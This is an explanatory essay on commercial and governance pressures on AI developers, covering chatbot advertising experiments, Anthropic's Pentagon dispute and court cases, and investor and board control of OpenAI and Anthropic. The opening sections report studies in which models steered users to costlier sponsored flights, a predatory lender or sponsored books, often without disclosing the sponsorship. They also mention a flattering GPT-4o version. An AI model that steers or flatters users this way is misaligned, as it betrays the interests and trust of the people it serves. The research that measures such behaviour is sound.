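In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt suggested, but did not require, that the model favour airlines that paid the booking company a commission. The model then had to recommend either a cheaper flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.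 On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

To find out whose interests affected the recommendations, the researchers varied the customer's wealth and the commission, and fitted the results to this formula:

P(sponsored) = σ(α + β(c₀ − c₁)/w + γrc₁)

Here c₁ is the price of the sponsored flight, c₀ the price of the cheaper one, w the customer's wealth and r the commission rate. The function σ converts the total into a probability, and α measures a model's basic leaning towards the sponsor. A high β means the model recommends the sponsored flight less often when the extra cost takes a larger share of the customer's wealth. A high γ means it recommends that flight more often when the commission is larger. Most models responded to the customer's wealth, but their response to the commission was less consistent.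 A mild hint in the instructions therefore seems to have mattered more than the amount the company stood to earn.

In a second test, the customer asked to book a particular flight that was not sponsored. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative 88% of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers, but models that mentioned the sponsored flight often didn't disclose the sponsorship. GPT-5.1 failed to disclose it 89% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98%, even though Claude was among the models least likely to recommend the more expensive flight in the first test. Nobody had told the models to disclose the sponsorship, but a company could instruct them to.

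However, instructions to act only in the customer's interest do not always work. Given such instructions, most models recommended fewer sponsored flights, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended more, often in over 90% of trials. In another test, GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored predatory lender 71% of the time. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, so each company would need to test its current ones.

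Users can partly protect themselves. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the flight test on twelve models. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% in the ten models that anyone can download, and from 53.0% to zero in two older OpenAI models. But only a user who suspects a problem or is unusually careful would ask for the table.

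Those experiments used simulated customers, but Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied 2,012 real people. All were frequent e-book readers, and each chose a book to receive. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading models. The last column of the table shows how accurately people identified the sponsored books afterwards, scoring anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

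| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Placed high in search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Shown first by a chatbot, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

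Persuasion had a large effect and position had little. The gap between the first two rows could be due to chance, which supports OpenAI's decision to keep advertisers out of the answer. Labels did not significantly reduce persuasion, so a company that let sponsors into the answer could not make up for it by labelling the product "Sponsored".

The harm in this experiment was probably small. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average than the others. Participants could exchange their book for a dollar, and those persuaded by a chatbot kept theirs about as often as everyone else. After learning about the promotion, only about 5% more of them gave the book up. A chatbot that steered a shopper to a flight at twice the price would do much more harm.

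### Whether the separation holds

Wider access is a strong argument for advertising in chatbots. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) says that advertising helps keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion weekly users, many of whom presumably could not or would not pay $8 a month. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to protect ChatGPT's answers from advertising's influence, since subscriptions and business customers bring in far more revenue than advertising and depend on trust in the product.

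Critics reply that a company can bias answers towards sales without taking orders from any advertiser. Suppose someone asks how to stop an office chair squeaking. One version of ChatGPT explains which bolt to tighten, and another also compares new chairs. The second version gives the advertising system more information, because OpenAI's rules allow the system to draw on ChatGPT's replies as well as the user's messages when personalisation is on. If managers compare the two versions in an A/B test and count advertising revenue, the second may win even though no furniture company influenced either version.

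OpenAI's promise not to optimise for time spent does not fully answer this objection. It does not cover clicks or how often people return, a measure that helped the flattering version of GPT-4o win its test in 2025. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that users cannot check whether training has biased the answers towards a product, because they have no access to the training data or methods.

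There is little evidence from the deployed product. OpenAI reported in March that advertisements had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that users seldom dismissed them, but it did not publish the measures. Trust would also be a poor test. In the book experiment, people who used a chatbot were more satisfied than those who used search, even when the chatbot steered them, and most did not notice the steering.

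Outside researchers could test whether advertising influences ChatGPT's answers by sending it the same questions repeatedly and recording how often it names products, which brands it names, the products' prices and whether it ends by suggesting a purchase. Comparing free accounts with subscribers' accounts would show whether their answers differ, but would miss a bias trained into a model that both groups use. Researchers could partly get around this by tracking whether ChatGPT names a brand more often after the brand starts advertising. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports a gradual expansion to 83 countries by October, so researchers could also compare answers in each country before and after advertising began there.

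A slow drift that affected every country and brand alike would still be hard to detect with these tests. To rule that out, an independent auditor would need to see which reward signals OpenAI uses in training and which figures its managers look at when they choose a version to launch. If neither the training nor the choice of version took advertising revenue, clicks or return visits into account, that would be good evidence that the separation holds.

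## What business and government customers ask for

A bank or an army that spends millions of dollars a year on AI can write its demands into a contract, while an ordinary user cannot inspect how a developer trains its chatbot. Businesses mostly want models that work reliably and don't embarrass them. The US military wanted Anthropic to lift two limits on the use of its models. When the company refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

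### Why businesses pay for reliability

A company that uses a model to deal with its own customers pays for many of the model's mistakes. Suppose an insurer needs 100,000 letters a month. Model A costs 5 cents a letter and gets one in 1,000 seriously wrong. Model B costs 3 cents and gets three in 1,000 wrong. If each bad letter costs $50 to put right, model A costs the insurer $10,000 a month in total and model B costs $18,000. The insurer has good reason to buy the more reliable model, even if no regulator requires it.

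Mistakes can do more damage when a model acts by itself. As Franzen reports, Anthropic told investors that it is unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the company using it, and that human reviewers may not be able to keep up with agents. A buyer facing these risks will want an agent that asks for approval before signing anything.

An insurer will pay for a model that keeps customers' records private, but it gains almost nothing if the model refuses to help a stranger make a biological weapon. Business demand therefore supports reliability and security much more than protection against catastrophes.

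### Whether buyers choose on safety

Anthropic has long argued that safety and quality go together. When it raised $13 billion, Anthropic (2025) said that its focus on safety and its research "underpin the performance and reliability of our models". Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, describes the company's status as a public benefit corporation as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. According to Nolan, Anthropic also tells investors in the prospectus that employees who joined for the safety mission might leave if they felt the company was not living up to it.

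Anthropic also sells on price. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports the company's statement that a newer model cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with an earlier one. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible, and that it played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

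Businesses supply most of Anthropic's revenue. PitchBook (2026), a firm that researches private companies, put their share at 80% in June. *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, points out that subscriptions bring in only about a fifth of revenue, and that individual subscribers supply even less because subscriptions include business plans. Anthropic also leaves individual subscribers out when it calculates how much existing customers have increased their spending.

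There is little independent evidence that these businesses chose Claude because it was safer. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time in April 2026. But the analyst interviewed by Morningstar attributed the company's growth mainly to Claude Code, which sells because it writes useful software. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, and Mowshowitz linked this to a period when its models compared less well with rivals' models. If customers had bought Claude mainly for safety, a few months of weaker performance should have mattered less.

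Price matters more to some buyers than others. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, each pay Anthropic $100,000 or more a year, but that this is less than 0.1% of their expenses. Such companies can afford to pay extra for a model they trust. Price may matter more to heavier users. A consultant told Axios about a client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month, and the chief executive of one technology company called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential".

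Business buyers care about trust as well as cost, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* cites surveys in which buyers report continuing problems with reliability and security. Buyers who want security may well prefer a developer with a reputation for caution. That would reward Anthropic commercially for some of its safety work, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

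Some business customers want to break the rules. Outside experts cited by Fried say that much of the revenue Anthropic earns from violations of its usage policies may come from distillation, in which a customer sends a model an enormous number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic loses sales now by stopping this but protects itself from a cheaper imitation later, so it has a long-term commercial reason to enforce its policies. It has less to gain from catching a customer who harms only outsiders.

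### Anthropic's two refusals

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The Pentagon later sought to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", including the most sensitive military and intelligence work. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

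Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusals in a public statement in February 2026. He said that current AI models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with the technology. The government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a capable model could combine millions of these records into detailed profiles. A promise to obey the law would therefore not have ruled out the surveillance Anthropic wanted to prevent.

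Negotiations failed, and on 27 February Trump directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk. Such a label has a wider effect than cancelling a contract because it restricts the military's own use of Claude and also stops defence contractors from using it in their Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

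The original contract's full value equals about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so the company could afford to lose it. The label was a greater threat because an aircraft maker or a cloud company might find it simpler to drop Claude altogether than to keep it out of military projects.

### Two designations and two courts

The department designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) identifies the laws as section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which covers the armed forces, and section 4713 of title 41, which covers public contracts.

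| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| Interim ruling | 26 March: designation blocked | 8 April: designation left in place |
| Main ruling | August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |

In August, the San Francisco court found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). It also held that the government had violated the company's right to free speech. The department replied that the ruling did not help Anthropic in Washington because the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (MLex,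 2026).

The Washington court agreed with the government in September. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to consider keeping Claude in its systems a security risk of a kind the law covers. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The court had doubted the free-speech argument since April, when it wrote that Anthropic "does not show that its speech has been chilled" during the case (MeriTalk). But it also accepted in April that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm while the case continued, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

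The section 4713 designation therefore still stands. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The department refused in June to reconsider the designation, and in September a senior official, Emil Michael, publicly reaffirmed it despite comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, took the episode as a sign that the administration was not entirely united about the company.

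### Who should decide on lawful military use

The government argues that Congress, the courts and elected leaders decide what the military may do, and that a supplier should not add its own restrictions. A company that sells trucks to the army does not choose where soldiers drive them. Unlike a president, Anthropic's leaders are not accountable to voters. The administration accused Anthropic of trying to dictate military policy, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

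The argument is also practical, because a commander who relies on a model needs to know that it will work during an operation. If the supplier's contract forbids certain uses, the commander may have to ask the company's permission or find out mid-operation that the model refuses. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, the conservative legal blogger Eastman (2026) summarised the September ruling as meaning that the Pentagon need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

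Anthropic replies that a department that dislikes its terms can buy from someone else. At a hearing in May, its lawyer said the law required Hegseth to try less intrusive measures before using a label that the government normally reserves for companies from hostile countries (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). The company also said the case affects every federal contractor whose views the government dislikes.

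Both sides accept that the Pentagon may refuse to buy Claude, and the government's argument justifies that refusal well. The argument is less convincing as a reason to restrict contractors. An engineering firm that uses Claude to check the wording of a maintenance manual is not conducting surveillance or firing a weapon, so Anthropic's two exceptions would not affect that work. The government's argument is stronger when a contractor builds Claude into a system that the military will operate, because the restrictions would then apply to the military's use of that system.

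Anthropic's position also carries a risk. If every supplier could choose which lawful uses to allow, a future company might refuse to support a war that most voters wanted. But Anthropic asked for two narrow exceptions, not a general veto. Its argument about reliability also had merit, since a developer knows more than its customers about how often its model fails.

### What rivals accepted and how customers reacted

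xAI had already agreed to let the military use Grok for any lawful purpose in classified systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Trump's order against Anthropic. It accepted "all lawful purposes" but said that the contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its own safety filters and have staff with security clearances involved.

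OpenAI's wording gave the department more freedom than Anthropic's. OpenAI's contract barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy required human control. A change in department policy could therefore weaken the protection, unless the contract tied the department to the older rules. After several days of criticism, OpenAI and the department added a sentence prohibiting intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Sam Altman admitted that the hurried deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

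US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on 28 February from the day before, according to Sensor Tower. US downloads of Claude rose 37% on 27 February and another 51% the next day, and Claude reached the top of Apple's chart of free apps. These figures cover only a few days and do not show how many people stayed away from ChatGPT. Emarketer forecasts that ChatGPT will have almost seven times as many American users as Claude in 2026. Still, the complaints came just before OpenAI strengthened its contract, so they may have helped to tighten a standard that competition for a government customer had loosened.

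Anthropic was more worried about the reaction of business customers. In March, its executives told the San Francisco court that more than 100 of these customers had contacted the company with doubts, and that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The executives had an interest in making the harm sound large, because the company was asking the court to stop it.

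Anthropic's revenue did not fall afterwards. The company earned slightly more in the third quarter than in the whole first half of the year, and it overtook OpenAI on Ramp's count of business customers within two months of Trump's order. It might have grown faster without the label, but most companies evidently did not abandon a useful product over the dispute. Anthropic still warns in its prospectus that the conflict could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court cases end, and that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

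Anthropic was able to keep its two rules because it had many other customers. A smaller developer that depended on the Pentagon for half its income would have found it much harder to refuse.

### Political neutrality as a condition of sale

The US government has used its purchasing power to influence what AI models say about politics. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Truth-seeking includes giving accurate answers about history and science and acknowledging uncertainty. Under the neutrality principle, the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the "dogmas" that models should not favour.

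Trump's order cited a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures, such as popes and Vikings, in its images. Google's Gemini had produced images like these in early 2024, and public ridicule was enough to make Google pause the feature more than a year before the order.

The White House budget office issued detailed guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Sellers must provide documents such as a usage policy and a description of the model, as well as a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Agencies must also put the principles into new contracts. Under those contracts, a seller that breaks the principles and fails to fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model.

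Developers published new tests of political bias that autumn. OpenAI used about 500 questions worded from different political positions and said that GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than its earlier models. Anthropic gave six models pairs of requests written from opposing political positions and measured whether the models helped equally well with both.

| Model | Even-handedness score in Anthropic's test, 2025 |
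|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Anthropic designed the test and used a Claude model to grade the answers, which may have favoured its own products. All six models tested are now old. The test also measures only whether a model treats two sides alike, not whether its answers are true, so a model that treated a well-supported claim and a false one equally would score well.

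It is hard to tell how much the order changed how models behave. OpenAI had already revised its Model Spec in February 2025 to put more weight on intellectual freedom, and Anthropic said it had been training Claude for even-handedness since early 2024. Both companies also had a commercial reason to avoid alienating half of American voters. The order probably had a clearer effect on what developers disclose, because they must now give documents to agencies that want to buy their models.

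Neutrality is also harder to define in a contract than a delivery date. If a civil servant asks a model what causes a pay gap and the answer mentions discrimination, the civil servant may consider it accurate or ideological, and the agency, as the customer, decides whether to complain. A developer that wants to keep the contract may then train its models to avoid answers that the current administration dislikes, even if they are true. The order partly guards against this because it also calls for truthfulness and lets a developer comply by disclosing its system prompt, specification or test results.

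## Investors' control over OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have raised large sums from investors while giving much of the final authority to people those investors do not choose. They did this so that a decision made for safety could stand even if it cost the company money. How well this works depends on what investors can do without a majority of the votes.

### What funders can make a developer do

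In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, the directors appoint the chief executive, and the chief executive decides what to release. Shareholders seldom vote on a product, so they influence its behaviour mainly by threatening to replace the people in charge. Early investors often negotiate for more power. Before Anthropic's listing, holders of its preferred shares elected one of seven directors, Yasmin Razavi. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that some new share issues made without that director's approval triggered protections for existing investors.

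Investors can also attach conditions to their money. In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that let investors ask for their money back if the company did not restructure within two years. The following spring, the Japanese group SoftBank led a $40 billion investment that could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. These conditions made it expensive for OpenAI to keep its old form of control, though they did not cover how ChatGPT should behave.

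Investors can sometimes influence a company just by complaining, as when OpenAI's investors questioned its erotic mode. A company that will need more money next year has reason to listen even to investors who cannot outvote it. Business partners have similar leverage. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, but Anthropic relies on their cloud marketplaces for much of its revenue.

Employees paid in shares also have a stake in profit, and they can leave. At OpenAI in 2023, employees' threat to leave mattered more than any investor's vote.

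### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and added a commercial subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary and chose its own successors, so investors could not elect or remove a director. On 17 November 2023, the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on its board. After the board dismissed Altman, Microsoft offered jobs to him and to any staff who wanted to follow. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors resigned. Many also stood to lose money, because OpenAI had been arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and all but one of the directors who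 had dismissed him left the board.

Two Harvard legal scholars, Fried and Reiter (2026), argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman at least partly because they believed the company's safety mission required it. They add that the attempt backfired, since some of the most safety-minded researchers later left to start potential competitors. But a law firm that OpenAI hired to review the dismissal attributed it to a breakdown of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development as causes. The crisis was therefore a poor test of whether a board can stop a dangerous product, but it did show that OpenAI's directors could not enforce a decision when nearly all the staff opposed it and a rich partner was ready to hire those staff.

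### OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the non-profit would give up control of the business. Former employees and other critics objected, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise the non-profit's charitable assets, were already examining the plan. OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would stay in control.

OpenAI completed the conversion of its business into a public benefit corporation on 28 October 2025. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the corporation. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation appoints and can remove the corporation's directors, which gives it far more power than a quarter of the shares normally would. Investors received ordinary shares in place of their old ones, whose returns OpenAI had capped.

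The attorneys general set conditions before agreeing not to oppose the plan. On questions of safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. The foundation's safety committee can order the company to halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

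As written, these terms are stricter than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation, which lets directors weigh profit against safety. But they apply only if OpenAI treats an issue as one of safety, and in April 2025 it treated ChatGPT's flattery as a matter of tone. At the time of the conversion, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the corporation's board, so they would mostly be supervising themselves. The conditions required OpenAI to have, within a year, at least two foundation directors who did not sit on the corporation's board.

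Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued it in 2024, alleging that it had betrayed its charitable purpose. In March 2025, a federal judge refused to block OpenAI's conversion to a public benefit corporation while the case continued. The suit has not undone the conversion, and ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) noted that OpenAI was still a public benefit corporation in November 2026.

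OpenAI has also been preparing to list its shares. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the company was considering a listing at a valuation of up to $1 trillion. Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify their agreement should its structure make it hard to get a reasonable price. A listing could therefore weaken the safety conditions before any new shareholder had voted.

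### Who elects Anthropic's board

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose directors who would take its mission seriously. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect their own successors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the trust would elect one of five directors, then two, then three. Trust-appointed directors first became a majority in April 2026, according to Kingston, a business ethics professor.

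For its listing, Anthropic added special shares for its founders and employees. The table combines descriptions from Anthropic's prospectus and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

| Class | Holder | Power | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One vote per share, at most 49.9% of the total | Yes |
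| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | No votes, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company owned by seven founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on certain limited matters | No |

Class F and Class T shares give control over different decisions. The founders cannot use their 50.1% to vote out the trust's directors, and the trust cannot vote on general shareholder proposals. Together, the founders and the trust elect every director, so outside investors no longer elect one of their own.

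Any four of Anthropic's seven founders can decide how to cast the Class F vote, according to Wise's *Anthropic IPO Live* (2026). If no majority of them agrees, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Class F ends once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven for 90 days. Until then, the founders can give away nearly all their ordinary shares and keep control of the Class F vote. After Class F ends, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow any attempt by shareholders to replace them.

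The employees' role is the least clear. *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, September 2026) cited a report that Class E would break ties on some issues. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes Class E as having a vote on specified protections. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust's majority is secure only while either the founders or the employees support the trust.

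### If a safety delay became expensive

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that would bring in $3 billion a month, and its safety staff want three more months of testing. The delay would cost $9 billion in revenue, more than half of what the company earned in the third quarter of 2026. Shareholders would not normally vote on the delay, because managers and the board make that decision. A dispute would instead be over who sits on the board or over a shareholder proposal.

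If the founders and the trust both wanted to wait, public shareholders could not stop them. Even if every other Class A shareholder voted against the founders, the founders' side would have at least 50.1% of the vote. Shareholders could sue, but Delaware law protects directors of a public benefit corporation who make an informed, disinterested and rational choice between profit and the public purpose. Their remaining option would be to sell their shares. If that lowered the share price, raising money would become more expensive for Anthropic and its employees' pay would be worth less. By Mowshowitz's count, the company had $131 billion on hand but had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, so it cannot ignore its share price for long.

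Suppose Anthropic's founders want to launch a product and the trust wants to wait. According to Popular AI, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, so it would have to persuade the directors it chose or replace them. Four of the seven directors could then order the delay or dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

However, one of the trust's four board seats was empty in early October 2026, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. Under the rules then in force, the chief executive broke ties, as loops explains, so Amodei could have decided to launch if the board had tied on the delay. The trust could prevent this by filling the seat, which it had left vacant since May.

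Even with a full board, the founders might appeal to the staff. If Mowshowitz is right, the employees' votes could let the founders override the trust. Employees would have reasons to support either side, since a delay might reduce the value of their shares, but many of them joined because of the safety mission. They could also threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did, with or without a formal vote.

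If the founders wanted to wait and the trust's directors wanted to launch, those directors would have the votes to replace Amodei. This outcome is unlikely, because they would then need to run the company without its founders, and perhaps without the researchers loyal to the founders.

Public shareholders would decide the outcome only if the founders were divided. Suppose three founders supported a proposal to end the delay, three opposed it and one abstained, while 60% of Class A votes supported it. The Class F votes would also split 60 to 40, and the proposal would pass. The board might still refuse to follow it, because many shareholder proposals are only advisory.

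### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion, in what the Associated Press called the biggest public offering ever. The price rose 17% on the first day, which valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion. Anthropic had told buyers in the prospectus that they generally could not affect any shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote".

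Investors have grown used to such terms. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, the shares of technology companies with more than one class have outperformed comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Founder control did not necessarily cause the higher returns, because successful founders may simply be better able to demand it. But the figures suggest that protecting founders from shareholders need not deter investors.

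The founders also have a personal interest in the share price. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. They have promised to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, which would leave each with about $4 billion. The pledge reduces what a founder would personally lose from a delay, although the causes that receive the donations would also receive less.

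Anthropic warns of catastrophic risks from AI in the prospectus, but Mowshowitz thought the document treated the dangers briefly and presented most problems of controlling AI as ordinary engineering. He also noted that Anthropic plans to use AI to speed up its own AI research and expects to lose to rivals if it fails to do so. An investor who accepts that account has a reason to oppose a long delay.

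Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that Anthropic had written little about the risks to everyone else and called for a second prospectus for the public. This imbalance is not surprising, because securities law is meant to inform investors. Still, Anthropic's claim to balance investors' interests with the public's is hard to check when it describes the risks to investors in much more detail.

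### Whether the structures protect the mission

Supporters of public benefit corporations argue that an ordinary board can be forced to put money first. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave ABC News the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even if the directors had considered Musk the wrong person to run a public forum, he said, refusing such a high offer would have breached their duties to shareholders. The board of a public benefit corporation could have taken the public's interest into account. Anthropic makes a broader version of this case in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which presents the trust as a way to align the company's governance with its mission.

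The legal duty allows directors to put the public first but puts little pressure on them to do so. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so a person harmed by a model cannot sue on that basis. Experts interviewed by ABC News said that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when that benefit becomes costly. She also wondered whether competition from permissive Chinese models would lead American companies to relax their guardrails. Earlier publicly traded public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are much smaller and offer little guidance.

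Critics have doubted the trust's independence for years. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule or end the trust under terms that Anthropic had not published. Fried and Reiter confirm that, before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could do so, a power they call a "kill switch". In October 2026, loops was still asking Anthropic to publish the trust agreement. Mowshowitz objects instead that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its four current members are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist.

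The record so far is mixed. Anthropic kept its two restrictions on military use even though it expected the resulting dispute with the Department of War to be very expensive. But in February 2026, two months before the trust's directors became a majority of the board, it dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally. Both decisions predate the listing, so they are weak evidence of how the new structure will work.

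Fried and Reiter worry that such guardians may do too much. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. Unilever bought it in 2000 and let an independent board protect the brand's social mission. In 2021, the board announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli partner's licence, because it considered sales there inconsistent with its values. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. Unilever then gave the partner a permanent right to sell the ice cream, the opposite of what the directors had wanted. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's crisis, where the directors put investors' money at risk and set back their own cause.

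Two failures are a small sample, and they call for different remedies. OpenAI's directors might have done better with a clearer explanation and the support of senior staff, neither of which requires giving investors more power. Fried has also worked as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. But the scholars' point about competition is hard to answer. If one company gives up a profitable product for the sake of its mission, a rival without guardians can sell it, so even a perfectly independent board can protect the public only from its own company.

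### Political spending on AI rules

Investors and developers also spend money to influence the laws that would bind every company. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other donors launched Leading the Future, a network of political groups, with more than $100 million in commitments. The network said it raised $125 million that year. Brockman donated his own money, but his wealth depends largely on OpenAI. The network supports a single national framework for AI and opposes differing state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had sponsored New York's safety law for the largest AI developers.

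Meta set up its own groups to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry. The *New York Times* reported in February 2026 that the company was preparing to spend $65 million.

Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to a group on the opposing side, Public First Action. The group supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and opposes overriding state laws without a strong federal standard. Leading the Future raised more than six times that amount in its first year.

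Both sides have commercial reasons for their positions. A developer that sells in fifty states saves money by following one set of rules, and an investor in many small AI companies gains if those rules are light. Anthropic already publishes safety policies and tests its models, so a law requiring this of everyone would cost it less than it would cost a rival that does neither. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to win regulations that would hurt start-ups. Anthropic denied this and pointed out that it had supported exempting smaller companies. A law with that exemption would mainly bind Anthropic and its largest competitors, and would make it less costly for any of them to be careful.

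## Promises to pause when rivals do not

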